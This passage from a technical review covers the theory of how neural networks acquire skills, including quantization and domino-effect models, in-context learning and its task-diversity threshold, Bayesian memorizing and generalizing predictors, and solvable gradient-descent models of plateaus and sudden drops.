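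In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the tokens' learning times approximately followed a power law, with many early and progressively fewer late. The drops in loss had similar shapes whether they came early or late. Wang and colleagues therefore replaced every token's drop with the same average shape, keeping only the learning times, and could still reproduce the rate at which the total loss fell. The same procedure worked when they varied the amount of data or model size instead of training time. In their examples from three runs with different seeds, the same token improved at about the same point each time.

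This supports the idea that a smooth loss curve averages over changes that happen at different times, but it is weaker evidence that skills are indivisible. A sigmoid can be wide or narrow, so it fits a gradual decline as well as a sudden one. A single sigmoid also merges the several drops that Michaud and colleagues would expect for a polygenic token. Wang and colleagues say they use the sigmoid to locate the main drop and do not claim that learning follows it exactly.

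A power law in learning times does not show that frequency caused it. Learning time was related to how common a token is, but tokens that need longer context to predict were also learned later. This could be because the patterns that predict them are rare or because they are hard to learn.

### The domino effect

Three of the four creators of the quantization model later tested its assumption about training time. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Physics of Skill Learning*, trained a small network on two independent sparse parity tasks, one ten times rarer than the other. Under the $1/p$ rule, the rarer task should take ten times as long to learn, but it took only about twice as long. The network began to improve rapidly on it just as it finished learning the more common one. They call this the domino effect.

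The optimizer seems to cause this order. Plain gradient descent adds up the gradients from all tasks, so a task that appears a tenth as often makes a tenth as much progress per step. Adam, the usual choice for language models, divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient. SignGD, an extreme version of Adam, uses only the sign of the gradient and moves every weight by the same amount. If the common task pushes a weight by $+0.9$ and the rare one by $-0.1$, the sum is positive and the rare task has no influence on the step. Once the network has learned the common task, only the $-0.1$ remains, and the weight moves a full step in the direction the rare task needs.

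*Physics of Skill Learning* illustrates this with a simplified model in which each skill corresponds to a direction in weight space. With plain gradient descent, the time needed to learn the rarer skill grew roughly as $1/p$. With SignGD, the rarer skill never took more than about twice as long as the common one, however rare it was. Adam fell in between.

A simpler set of equations describes the competition. Let $u_i$ be the unlearned part of skill $i$, which starts at 1 and falls towards 0. Then

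$$\frac{du_i}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{p_i u_i}{\sum_j p_j u_j + N_0}.$$

The numerator is the strength of the skill's gradient. The denominator sums over the skills still competing for the network's weights, and $N_0$ represents effort lost to noise. When $N_0=0$, a skill ten times rarer than its only competitor takes 1.6 times as long to reach 95% of its final level, and a skill a hundred times rarer takes 2.0 times as long. When $N_0$ is much larger than the sum, the network learns each skill at the rate $\eta p_i/N_0$, and the $1/p$ rule holds again.

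The solution satisfies $u_i = C^{p_i}$, where $C$ is the same for all skills and falls from 1 towards 0, so the more common skill is always ahead for any value of $N_0$. In these equations, frequency still determines the order in which independent skills of equal difficulty are learned, but the time between learning one skill and the next depends on the optimizer and the noise.

If the network learns skills one after another, each taking the same time, it learns $n \propto S$ skills in $S$ steps, and the loss falls as $S^{-\alpha}$ instead of $S^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$. For $\alpha=0.4$, this raises the scaling exponent from 0.29 to 0.40. When Ziming Liu and colleagues repeated the multitask parity experiment with various settings of Adam, the exponents for the best settings tended to lie between the two predictions.

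Chinchilla's exponents don't settle the question either. The parameter exponent of 0.34 implies a data exponent of 0.25 under the quantization model and 0.34 under the domino model. The original fit gave 0.28, close to the quantization model's prediction, but *Physics of Skill Learning* cites a later fit to the same measurements that gave 0.37, closer to the domino model's.

A network that is too small for all the skills may not learn them in order of frequency. In the simplified model, the skills then have to share directions, so progress on one can undo progress on another. With 40 skills in 10 dimensions, an optimizer called Lion learned some skills completely and failed on others, including some of the more common ones.

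### Skills that build on other skills

*Physics of Skill Learning* also describes an experiment in which frequency cannot explain the order of learning, because all the tasks were equally common. A network had to compute three parities from the same 32 bits: the parity of bits 1 and 2, the parity of bits 3 and 4, and the parity of all four. The third answer is the parity of the first two answers. The network learned the two short parities first and began to improve on the third as soon as it had learned them.

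To test whether the third task came last only because a four-bit parity is harder, the researchers replaced it with the parity of bits 5 to 8, which has the same length but no connection to the other tasks. The network learned this version much later than the original, so the short parities had evidently helped it learn that one.

Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025), in *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, describe how hierarchy similarly affects the amount of data a network needs. In their grammar, each of $v$ symbols expands into lower-level symbols in one of $m$ equally likely ways, over $L$ levels. A network that classifies the resulting strings needs about $vm^L$ examples to learn the rules. With $v=m=8$, two levels require about 500 examples and three require about 4,100. The rules are equally frequent in both cases, so the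 increase comes entirely from depth. The test error follows a sigmoid as data grows, whereas in Hutter's table with equally common features it decays exponentially.

The best evidence on the order in which language models learn skills is a 2026 study of pretraining by Liu, Sun and colleagues. They tested saved copies of models from four families on 53 simple tasks and 38 composite ones. Composite tasks usually emerged no earlier than their components. Copying came first, followed by simple string operations and reading facts from a passage, then translation and world knowledge, and finally multi-step arithmetic. Across 45 pairs of models, the orders had an average rank correlation of 0.81, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means no relation.

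The agreement held when emergence meant reaching a fixed accuracy, such as 80%, but the average correlation fell to about 0.5 when it meant reaching a certain fraction of a model's own best score. Liu, Sun and colleagues explain that a weak model can reach half of its own best score without being able to do the task.

A composite task could also emerge after its components without building on them. If a model turns "run" into "running" 70% of the time and capitalizes correctly 70% of the time, with independent errors, it gets both right only 49% of the time. It would pass a 50% threshold on each component before passing it on the composite, even if it had learned all three tasks separately. The saved copies of the model were about 20 billion tokens apart, and a component and composite that emerged within the same interval counted as in the expected order.

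The models' internal activations provide some further evidence of shared structure. For each task, the researchers averaged the activations on prompts that a model answered correctly. Tasks with similar averages tended to improve at similar times, so the researchers could predict the accuracy curves of composite tasks they had left out ($R^2$ of 0.68 to 0.84, depending on the model). When they predicted from simple tasks alone, the average error rose by 0.135 on an accuracy scale from 0 to 1. Composite tasks therefore share something that their components don't capture.

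The study did not measure how often the training text uses each skill. Two of the models, Amber and Crystal, trained on very different mixtures, Amber's mostly natural language and Crystal's oriented towards code, yet the orders in which they learned the skills had a correlation of 0.87. This counts somewhat against frequency alone explaining the order, but doesn't rule it out, because copying may be more common than arithmetic in both mixtures.

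### Frequency against difficulty

Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, put frequency and dependence into one formula. Suppose that a share $p$ of examples needs a certain skill. If the other examples push the weights in unrelated directions, each step of plain gradient descent moves the weights towards the skill by about $\eta p s$, where $s$ is the average push from an example that needs it. If the weights have a distance $d$ to cover, the learning time is

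$$T \approx \frac{d}{\eta\,p\,s} = \frac{\kappa}{\eta\,p}, \qquad \kappa=\frac{d}{s}.$$

$\kappa$ is called the conditional complexity because it depends on what the network has already learned. A network that can square numbers has a shorter way to compute $x^8$ than one that cannot. When all skills have the same $\kappa$, the formula reduces to the $1/p$ rule that Michaud and colleagues had assumed. The derivation does not cover Adam, which can break the rule, as the domino effect shows.

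Minniti and colleagues first trained a network on 64 separate two-bit parity tasks of equal formal difficulty but different frequencies. The network tended to learn more common tasks earlier, with a rank correlation of $-0.80$ between frequency and learning time. In four repeats with new initial weights or a new assignment of frequencies, the correlation ranged from $-0.77$ to $-0.63$. Frequency therefore did not fully determine the order of learning, even among these equally difficult tasks.

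In another experiment, difficulty clearly outweighed frequency. Each of 32 tasks combined one bit of its own with a three-bit parity that it shared with seven other tasks. The answer was 0 if both the bit and the parity were 1, and 1 otherwise. Every example that needed a task's own bit also needed the shared parity, so the parity was needed at least as often. Yet on the task examined most closely, the network learned the task's own bit after about 750 steps and the shared parity after about 12,550.

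Between those two points, the loss on that task stayed near half a bit, the expected loss for a network that has learned only one of the parts. Half the time, the learned part is 0 and the answer is certainly 1, so the loss is zero. Otherwise, the answer is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the loss is one bit. This single run shows what the loss on a polygenic token could look like, with a separate drop for each skill needed to predict it.

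The most direct test set frequency against dependence. Minniti and colleagues built pairs of tasks in which the child's answer combined the parent's answer with a new parity. They then changed only how often the training data asked for each:

| How often the child appears, relative to its parent | Pairs in which the network learned the child first |
|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 0 of 96 |
| 2 times | 7 of 96 |
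| 5 times | 73 of 96 |

The parent task was never a strict prerequisite for the child task. When the child was common enough, the network usually learned it first. According to the formula, this happens if the child's advantage in frequency outweighs its added complexity. Most pairs switched order when the child was between two and five times as common as the parent, so learning the child without the parent was probably two to five times as hard as learning the parent.

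Dependence between tasks therefore matters more the longer a network takes to learn a composite task directly. In a deeper hierarchy of 60 such tasks, learning time was proportional to frequency to the power $-0.98$, and each extra level of depth increased it by only 14%. Five levels of depth delayed a task about as much as halving its frequency. Frequency explains most of the order in cases like this, where a network can learn a composite task directly with little extra training. Dependence has the larger effect when learning directly takes far more training, as with the four-bit parity that a network learned much sooner with the help of two shorter parities.

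Nobody knows which case is typical of language. Minniti and colleagues recovered 13 candidate skills from a small transformer that had learned to write numbers as English words, and those learned later tended to be rarer, but numbers follow a short list of rules. The all-or-nothing skills they recovered also captured only 45% to 53% of the variation in how training steps helped individual predictions, while the same number of components with graded and negative values captured 75% to 79%. For natural text, researchers have no agreed list of skills whose frequency and difficulty they could measure. They could still use the design of the parent and child experiment, by pretraining models on corpora that differ only in how often a composite skill appears and checking whether it is learned before its components.

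## Data diversity and the Bayesian account of in-context learning

The quantization model describes knowledge that a network stores in its weights. A language model can also do a new task after seeing a few examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. Ordinary training produces this in-context learning without being designed to. A network can often predict a training token either by recalling a stored answer or by working it out from the prompt. The variety of the training data strongly affects which method the network learns, and a Bayesian theory predicts the outcome without using the weights.

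### Data that favors learning from the prompt

In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022), Chan, Santoro and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer on Omniglot, which contains 20 handwritten copies of each of 1,623 characters from many alphabets. A training sequence showed eight images, each followed by its label, and then a ninth image for the model to label. The labels were arbitrary numbers, but each character normally kept the same number throughout training.

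In "bursty" sequences, the ninth character had already appeared three times. A second character had also appeared three times, so the model couldn't rely on choosing the most common label. It could either remember the ninth character's label or copy it from earlier in the sequence. In the remaining sequences, the characters were random, so the prompt rarely helped.

Two tests measured the methods separately. One used two characters that were absent from training, with four examples of each and the labels 0 and 1 assigned at random, so the model could get the answer only from the prompt. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The other used familiar characters with their usual labels, but the ninth character, which the model had to label, was not among the eight examples before it, so the model could answer only from memory. Guessing would then be right about once in 1,600 attempts.

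A larger share of bursty sequences improved learning from the prompt and weakened memory. With 90% bursty sequences, increasing the number of characters from 100 to 1,600 had the same effects, and increasing it to 12,800 by rotating and mirroring the images strengthened them further. The model saw each character less often when there were more of them, but this does not fully explain the weaker memory, because with 1,600 characters it memorized more slowly even for the same number of exposures per character.

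The models also relied more on the prompt when Chan and colleagues gave each character several possible labels, only one of which applied within a given sequence. More varied handwriting had a similar effect, because it hampered memorization more than it hampered copying from the prompt.

Unlike large language models, none of these models kept both abilities. Chan and colleagues obtained both by making some characters much more common than others, with the frequency of the character of rank $x$ proportional to $1/x^a$. With $a=0$, all characters were equally rare and the model learned only from the prompt. With large $a$, it memorized the ten most common characters and lost the ability to use the prompt. At $a=1$, roughly the exponent for word frequencies in natural languages, it did both well.

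The share of draws that goes to the most common characters suggests why. With 12,800 characters and $a=1$, the ten most common account for about 29% of draws, and the rarer characters account for the other 71%. At $a=2$, the top ten would account for 94%. The model did not memorize the rare characters at any exponent. Chan and colleagues caution that the best exponent may depend on the training setup.

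Whether in-context learning appears depends on the architecture as well as the statistics of the data. Chan and colleagues replaced the transformer with recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry forward a summary of fixed size. They matched the transformer's depth, hidden size and number of parameters, and tried many training settings. On the same data, no recurrent network did better than guessing on the new characters.

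### The task-diversity threshold

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) chose a problem with known ideal solutions. Each task is a hidden vector $w$ of eight numbers. A sequence contains up to 16 examples, each with a random input $x$ and an output $y = w\cdot x$ plus noise of variance $\sigma^2=0.25$. The transformer predicts each output from the earlier pairs. The training data used a fixed set of $M$ tasks, drawn once from a normal distribution, with new inputs and noise in every sequence.

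The best strategy for the training tasks is to average their vectors, giving more weight to those that fit the prompt:

$$\hat w_{\text{seen}}=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{M} w_i\,e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_{i=1}^{M} e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}},\qquad E_i=\sum_j (y_j-w_i\cdot x_j)^2 .$$

The best strategy for new tasks is ridge regression, a standard line-fitting method that pulls its estimate slightly towards zero:

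$$\hat w_{\text{ridge}}=(X^{\mathsf T}X+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^{\mathsf T}y .$$

The rows of $X$ are the inputs in the prompt. The training loss favors the first strategy for any finite $M$.

With up to about 64 tasks, the transformer followed the first strategy and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks it moved towards ridge regression, which somewhat raised its training loss. To locate a threshold, Raventós and colleagues trained models on more sequences from the same tasks. The extra training moved the predictions away from ridge regression when there were between $2^{10}$ and $2^{14}$ (16,384) tasks, and closer to it when there were $2^{15}$ (32,768) or more. The standard run had 128 million sequences, so even with 32,768 tasks the model saw each task about 3,900 times.

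Approximate memorization of the training tasks does not explain this result. Raventós and colleagues modified the first strategy by replacing each training task with a range of similar tasks, and chose the width of the range that worked best on new tasks, but the transformer still did better.

The threshold also depended on the network and its training. A smaller transformer had a threshold between $2^{11}$ and $2^{12}$ tasks, and making it deeper or wider raised the threshold. Weight decay, which keeps weights small, lowered it. With larger models, the threshold was roughly $2^{14}$, $2^{15}$ and $2^{16}$ tasks for vectors of 8, 16 and 32 numbers. This growth is modest compared with that of the number of tasks needed to cover the whole space, which grows exponentially with dimension.

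### The memorizing and generalizing predictors

Raventós and colleagues called in-context learning above the threshold non-Bayesian because it departs from the best inference based on the training tasks. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, argue that such learning can still be Bayesian if the inference also covers the choice between strategies. They use rational analysis, an approach from cognitive science that explains behavior as the best possible adaptation to an environment under limited resources.

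They compare a trained network with two ideal predictors. The memorizing predictor has a prior that covers only the $D$ training tasks. The generalizing predictor has a prior that covers the whole distribution from which the researchers drew those tasks. After a prompt $s$, their predictions for the next item are

$$M(\text{next}\mid s)=\sum_{d=1}^{D}p(w_d\mid s)\,f_{w_d}(\text{next}),\qquad G(\text{next}\mid s)=\int p(w\mid s)\,f_w(\text{next})\,dw,$$

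where $f_w$ is the prediction for a known task $w$.

Wurgaft and colleagues tested the account in three settings. The first is the linear regression problem. In the second, a transformer predicts the type of the next ball drawn from an urn, given the earlier draws. The third is a classification problem like the one with handwritten characters, in which the last item is a noisy copy of an earlier one. In this problem, the memorizing predictor looks the item up among those in the training set, while the generalizing predictor copies the label of the closest match in the prompt.

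A small version of the urn problem shows the difference. Suppose that training used only two urns, one with 20% red balls and one with 80%, and that a prompt from a new urn with 60% red contains 12 red and 8 blue balls. The second training urn is $4^{12-8}=256$ times as likely as the first to produce this prompt, so the memorizing predictor gives red a probability of

$$\frac{256\times0.8+1\times0.2}{257}\approx0.80 .$$

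The generalizing predictor treats every proportion of red as equally likely before seeing any data. It adds one to each count, which gives $(12+1)/(20+2)\approx0.59$, close to the true 60%.

In all three settings, the transformers behaved more like the generalizing predictor when they trained on more tasks. With an intermediate number of tasks, they showed what researchers call transient generalization: they first approached the generalizing predictor, then moved towards the memorizing one and lost much of their skill at new tasks. Chan and colleagues had seen an early sign of this when some of their models began by using the prompt and later relied on memory. Transient generalization occurs even in the urn problem, where the one-layer transformer has no induction heads, so the loss of these heads cannot be its general cause.

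### Deriving the odds between the predictors

Wurgaft and colleagues treat training as a comparison of two hypotheses. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds in favor of the memorizing predictor after training on data $S$ are

$$\eta=\log\frac{P(M\mid S)}{P(G\mid S)}=\log\frac{P(S\mid M)}{P(S\mid G)}+\log\frac{P(M)}{P(G)} .$$

Loss is a negative log-probability, so the first term after $N_{\text{eff}}$ effective samples is $N_{\text{eff}}\,\Delta L$. Here $\Delta L$ is the generalizing predictor's average loss on the training tasks minus the memorizing predictor's.

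The second term expresses a bias towards simple solutions. Wurgaft and colleagues set the prior probability of a predictor to be proportional to $2^{-K^\beta}$, where $K$ is the length of the shortest program that implements it. This length can't be computed in general, so they compress the predictor's code and stored data and use the smallest resulting file size instead. The memorizing predictor has to store every training task, so its $K$ grows with $D$.

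A network learns less from each sample than an ideal Bayesian would. If its excess loss falls as $A/n^{\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the excess added up over $N$ training steps grows as $N^{1-\alpha}$. Wurgaft and colleagues take $N_{\text{eff}}$ to grow at the same rate, which gives

$$\eta(N,D)=\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(D)-\ln 2\,\big(K_M(D)^\beta-K_G^\beta\big).$$

The predicted output is a weighted average of the two predictors, with weight $1/(1+e^{-\eta})$ on the memorizing one.

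This formula produces both phenomena. For a fixed amount of training, more tasks make the memorizing predictor longer to describe and reduce its advantage in loss, so $\eta$ falls below zero and the generalizing predictor dominates. For a fixed number of tasks, the loss term keeps growing while the complexity term stays the same. The network first favors the simpler, generalizing predictor and then switches when $\eta$ reaches zero, at

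$$N^*=\left[\frac{\ln 2\,(K_M^\beta-K_G^\beta)}{\gamma\,\Delta L}\right]^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}} .$$

The two urns can illustrate the switch. *Learning Source Structure* (Feder and Urbanke, 2026) studied an equivalent case with coins and found that knowing the two possible proportions saves 2.29 bits over 256 predictions. Suppose each stored urn adds 50 bits to the memorizing predictor's description, and the two predictors' descriptions are otherwise equally long. The table sets $\beta=\gamma=1$ and counts $N$ in sequences. The second row adds urns with 40% and 60% red, for which a similar calculation gives a saving of about 1.13 bits.

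| Training urns | Saving per sequence | Extra description | Switch if $\alpha=0$ | Switch if $\alpha=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.29 bits | 100 bits | 44 sequences | about 1,900 |
| 4 | 1.13 bits | 200 bits | 177 sequences | about 31,000 |

Doubling the number of urns doubles the extra description. It also roughly halves the saving, because the memorizing predictor needs about one more bit of evidence to identify the urn. The ratio of extra description to saving therefore rises about fourfold. With $\alpha=0.5$, the switching time grows as the square of this ratio, so it becomes about 16 times as long.

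### Fit and predictions

Wurgaft and colleagues fitted $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ on 80% of the combinations of training time and task diversity and kept the other 20% for testing. The formula closely matched the transformers' predictions in both groups. They repeated the analysis for 72 combinations of setting, network width, prompt length and dimension, each with 11 training runs. The average $R^2$ was 0.97 for regression, the average rank correlation 0.97 for urns, and the average agreement 0.92 for classification.

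The held-out conditions came from the same grid as the fitted ones, so predicting them is an easier test than predicting runs longer than any in the fit.

The predicted growth in switching time was a harder test. In the urn experiments, 100,000 training steps were enough for up to 128 urns, but Wurgaft and colleagues trained for 2 million steps with 256 urns and 10 million with 512. The time to reach the halfway point between the predictors grew faster than the number of urns, as predicted, but the last two switches came later than the formula predicted.

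Raventós and colleagues had measured a different time, the step at which a model comes closest to ridge regression. Below the threshold, this time grew only as $M^{0.47}$, so quadrupling the number of tasks multiplied it by 1.9. The two findings are compatible because a model can start to drift away from ridge regression early and still take very long to get halfway to memorization.

The two groups do disagree about what happens above the threshold. Raventós and colleagues trained small models for up to 2 million steps and found that models above the threshold only moved closer to ridge regression. Wurgaft and colleagues observed that such models can approach both predictors at once, but approach the memorizing one faster. On their account, the switch to memorization would come after the end of training for models above the threshold. The threshold becomes permanent only if $\Delta L$ shrinks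 to almost nothing. When a training run ends without a switch, we cannot tell from that run whether one would have come later.

### What the theory takes from observed training

Wurgaft and colleagues fit the theory's three parameters to the behavior of trained networks, not to their weights, and do so separately for each setup. For instance, $\beta$ falls as the network gets wider, which makes memorization more likely. To predict when a new kind of network will switch, a researcher would first have to train some networks of that kind.

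The two main assumptions, power-law learning and a bias towards simplicity, also come from what researchers have observed in training. The theory therefore shows what follows from these properties, but it does not explain why gradient descent has them. The formula fits clearly worse without the assumptions. If $\alpha$ is left out, memorization arrives much too early, and if $\beta$ is left out, the penalty on complex predictors is much too strong.

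The derivation of $N_{\text{eff}}$ is also loose. It divides the summed excess loss by the average loss of "the predictor", but the two predictors have different losses. If each had its own $N_{\text{eff}}$, multiplying that $N_{\text{eff}}$ by the predictor's loss would give the same number for both, and the evidence would cancel. The formula requires a shared $N_{\text{eff}}$, so $\gamma N^{1-\alpha}$ is better read as an assumption about the rate of learning than as a result.

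Details of the training procedure can make transformers depart from the predicted path. With a constant learning rate, they often stopped partway towards the memorizing predictor. Gradually lowering the rate helped some of them continue. In linear regression, this worked when the rate had first increased for 500 steps but not when it had increased for 5,000, although the data and the two predictors were the same in both cases.

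Wurgaft and colleagues also need to know the candidate strategies in advance, and they exclude the start of training, when neither predictor describes the network. Compressed file size is only a rough guide to how hard a strategy is for a transformer. In three classification conditions, they multiplied the size of the generalizing predictor's code by five to get a good fit. How hard a strategy is can also depend heavily on the architecture. In Chan and colleagues' experiment, recurrent networks never learned to use the prompt, even though the ideal strategies were the same for them as for the transformer.

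### Whether the number of tasks is what matters

Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, explain both phenomena in linear regression without fitting any training curves. They analyze kernel regression, a method that combines fixed features of the input without learning new ones. It needs fewer examples to learn simple polynomial patterns than complicated ones.

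The first useful pattern is the average training task. The next is found by multiplying each input in the prompt by its output and adding up the results. Applying this sum to the new input approximates ridge regression and gives a rough estimate of any task, even one outside the training set. Only the more complicated patterns depend on details of the particular training tasks. Generalization is thus a partly learned version of memorization, and it fades as the learner learns the remaining patterns.

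On this view, more tasks help mainly because a larger random sample more closely resembles the normal distribution it came from. Turnbull and Simon tested this with only four tasks in three dimensions, chosen so that they averaged to zero and varied equally in every direction, like the corners of a regular tetrahedron. A network with fixed random features generalized almost perfectly to new tasks and had not begun to memorize after a billion samples.

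They then trained 12-layer transformers on sets of 256 tasks that differed mainly in kurtosis, a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are. The transformer trained on an ordinary random set began to memorize first. Reducing the excess kurtosis to 30% of its original value delayed memorization, and the model trained on a set with no excess kurtosis kept generalizing for the whole run.

This result is hard to reconcile with Wurgaft and colleagues' complexity term. The sets contained equally many tasks, and the adjusted ones were symmetric, so they should take no more space to describe. The ideal memorizing predictors for the three sets also performed similarly on new tasks. One would not expect such different switching times based on file size. However, the kernel theory is narrower, because it covers only linear regression with normally distributed inputs. Its simplest generalizing pattern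 also recovers an average of only 64% of the true task vector for prompts of 16 examples in eight dimensions.

### Further tests of Bayesian prediction

Feder and Urbanke prevented the transformer from memorizing tasks by drawing new parameters for every training sequence. This left only one ideal predictor, which they could compute from the data source without fitting any parameters. In one experiment, each token stood for a pair of symbols that changed independently. When they scrambled the tokens' labels after training, the ideal predictor's extra loss after 1,024 tokens was 2.299 bits per token, and the transformer's was 2.309. When they instead changed the rules for both symbols partway through a sequence, the predicted extra loss was 0.345 bits and the measured loss was 0.350.

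A network's match to the ideal predictor depended on its size and training. When the pairing itself was hidden and differed between sequences, two-layer transformers had an extra loss of about 0.14 bits after 1,024 tokens, compared with 0.038 for the ideal predictor. Eight-layer models with more training reached 0.040. The ideal predictor is thus a good approximation of what training approaches, but it does not give the depth or number of training steps required. Feder and Urbanke expect the match to break down when training data are not fresh draws from a stable family of sources.

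Matching predictions also do not prove that a network has made the same inference. A learner that is sure half the balls in an urn are red predicts red with probability 50%, and so does one that thinks the share is equally likely to be 20% or 80%. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) separate such cases in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* by letting a model continue a prompt many times. In the first case, the long continuations would all be about half red. In the second, they would split into two groups, one about 20% red and the other about 80% red.

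With this method, Aswadi and colleagues again found both the diversity threshold and transient generalization. But when they gave a regression model trained on eight tasks a prompt from a task it wasn't trained on, the model's continuations matched neither the memorizing nor the generalizing predictor. They don't know whether the model departs from both predictors or their method fails on such prompts. Wurgaft and colleagues evaluated their formula only on prompts from training tasks, so their fit doesn't cover this case.

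*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) describes four strategies rather than two, because a model can memorize or generalize using the frequencies of either single tokens or pairs. The training loss plateaued near the losses of some of these strategies. When trained on enough different tasks, the network skipped memorization and switched abruptly to generalizing from pairs.

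A model that switches to memorization may keep its earlier strategy. In an experiment from *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* (2026), a small transformer learned to generalize and then memorized its training tasks. Removing the information most closely tied to the memorized tasks recovered about half of the performance on new tasks that the model had lost since its peak. This fits a weighted mixture of the two strategies better than a complete replacement of one by the other.

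Language models have shown a less orderly pattern. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) used eight sentiment and topic datasets with reversed labels to test models during pretraining. A prompt's examples might, for instance, label positive reviews negative. The models frequently switched between following the examples and keeping the labels' usual meanings, whereas the formula for two predictors allows only one switch, towards memorization. On a set of movie reviews, small models kept the usual meanings while large ones often followed the prompt. In Wurgaft and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, wider networks memorized more.

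The two kinds of test are not directly comparable, because following reversed labels requires a model to override knowledge that is normally correct. Applying the formula to language models would also require specifying the tasks in their training text and the wider distribution those tasks come from. Raventós and colleagues point out that it is unclear how to divide a text corpus into tasks or measure the tasks' diversity.

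## How gradient descent produces plateaus and sudden drops

The quantization model and the Bayesian account of in-context learning both assume how fast a network learns instead of deriving it from gradient descent. For a few very simple networks, the training equations have exact solutions, and these solutions contain a long plateau and a sudden drop.

### Growth that feeds on itself

Andrew Saxe, James McClelland and Surya Ganguli worked out the basic mechanism in 2014 using deep linear networks, which stack layers of weights with no nonlinear operation in between. Each layer multiplies the output of the layer before it, so the gradient for one layer contains the other layers' weights as a factor. If two layers start with small weights, both learn slowly. As the weights in either layer grow, the other layer learns faster, so learning accelerates.

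Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, applied this mechanism to multitask sparse parity, in which each skill consists of computing the parity of a few hidden bits. Their model contains a ready-made function $g_k$ for each skill. The function gives the correct parity, as $+1$ or $-1$, on examples of that skill and 0 on all others. Training only has to set two weights per skill:

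$$f=\sum_k a_k b_k\, g_k .$$

The target output is $S$ times the parity, so the strength of the skill, $R_k=a_kb_k$, has to grow from nearly 0 to $S$.

If skill $k$ makes up a share $p_k$ of the examples, it contributes $p_k(S-a_kb_k)^2/2$ to the squared-error loss. Gradient descent with very small steps then gives

$$\frac{da_k}{dt}=\eta\, p_k\, b_k\,(S-a_kb_k),\qquad \frac{db_k}{dt}=\eta\, p_k\, a_k\,(S-a_kb_k).$$

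If the two weights start equal, they stay equal, and their product follows

$$\frac{dR_k}{dt}=2\eta\, p_k\, R_k\,(S-R_k).$$

The factor $S-R_k$ is the remaining error, and the factor $R_k$ is the feedback between the layers. At first the error is large but the feedback is tiny, so the skill hardly improves. The solution is a sigmoid:

$$\frac{R_k(t)}{S}=\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{S}{R_k(0)}-1\right)e^{-2\eta p_k S t}} .$$

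Half of the skill is in place when the exponential term cancels the bracket before it, which happens at

$$t_{1/2}=\frac{\ln\!\left(S/R_k(0)-1\right)}{2\eta\, p_k\, S}.$$

This is the $1/p_k$ rule assumed in the quantization model. With $\alpha=0.6$, a skill's frequency is proportional to its rank to the power $-1.6$. The second skill therefore takes $2^{1.6}\approx3.0$ times as long to learn as the first, and the third takes 5.8 times as long.

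The half-learning time depends only logarithmically on the starting weights. A skill that starts at a thousandth of its final strength is half learned after 6.9 units of $1/(2\eta p_kS)$, and one that starts at a millionth is half learned after 13.8. Smaller starting weights lengthen the plateau but not the rise from 5% to 95%, which takes 5.9 units in both cases.

If both weights are exactly zero, both gradients are zero and the skill never improves. This point is a saddle, because the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) describes the same pattern for larger networks. A network with very small initial weights starts near the saddle at zero and stays there until it moves away in a direction that lowers the loss, which then drops suddenly. If the network still cannot fit the data, it approaches another saddle with a lower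 loss, and a new plateau begins.

### Frequency gives the order, layering gives the sharpness

A model with one layer of weights on the same ready-made functions shows what the second layer contributes. Its output is $\sum_k w_k g_k$, and each weight follows

$$\frac{dw_k}{dt}=\eta\, p_k\,(S-w_k),\qquad \frac{w_k(t)}{S}=1-e^{-\eta p_k t}.$$

Without the feedback factor, each skill improves fastest at the start, when its error is greatest. The table compares the two models for $S=1$ and $\alpha=0.6$, with time in units of $1/(\eta p_1)$ and a starting strength of 0.001 in the two-layer model.

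| Time | One layer, skill 1 | One layer, skill 2 | Two layers, skill 1 | Two layers, skill 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 28% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 95% | 63% | 29% | 0.7% |
| 5 | 99% | 81% | 96% | 3% |
| 10 | 100% | 96% | 100% | 42% |
| 15 | 100% | 99% | 100% | 95% |

In this comparison, frequency determines the order in which both models learn the skills. They learn the more frequent skill first, and the second takes three times as long to reach the halfway point. Only the two-layer model has a plateau, so the sharpness comes from layering.

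Nam and colleagues show that both models have the same scaling laws for training time, data and parameters, with exponents that match those of the quantization model. A smooth power law in the total loss is therefore compatible both with skills that appear suddenly and with skills that improve from the first step.

Because every skill here has the same target strength $S$, layering affects how sharply skills are learned but not their order. When target strengths differ, layering can change the order too, because learning time depends only on $p_k$ in the one-layer model but mainly on the product $p_kS$ in the two-layer model. Suppose skill A is twice as frequent as skill B, but B has three times the target strength. The one-layer model reaches half of A's target strength before half of B's, while the two-layer model reaches half of B's first if both skills start at 0.001.

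Plateaus can also have sources other than layering. *Scaling of learning time for high dimensional inputs* (2026) notes that a single-layer network has no saddle points in Saxe and colleagues' model. The paper's own model of unsupervised learning has saddle points that come from how individual neurons learn.

### Predicting when a real network learns each skill

An ordinary network has no built-in parity functions and must learn which bits matter. Nam and colleagues account for this by multiplying every $g_k$ by a constant $\mathcal B$, which multiplies the speed of learning by $\mathcal B^2$. They trained a two-layer network with 1,000 hidden neurons on a single parity task with three relevant bits out of 32. The best fit was $\mathcal B^2=1/22$, so the network learned 22 times more slowly than the model with built-in skills.

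They then trained the same kind of network on five skills with $\alpha=0.6$ and kept the constant fixed. The model gave good predictions of when each skill began to emerge. Because the constant absorbs the whole process of finding the relevant bits, this tests the spacing between skills. The model cannot predict how long the first skill takes to emerge in a new kind of network.

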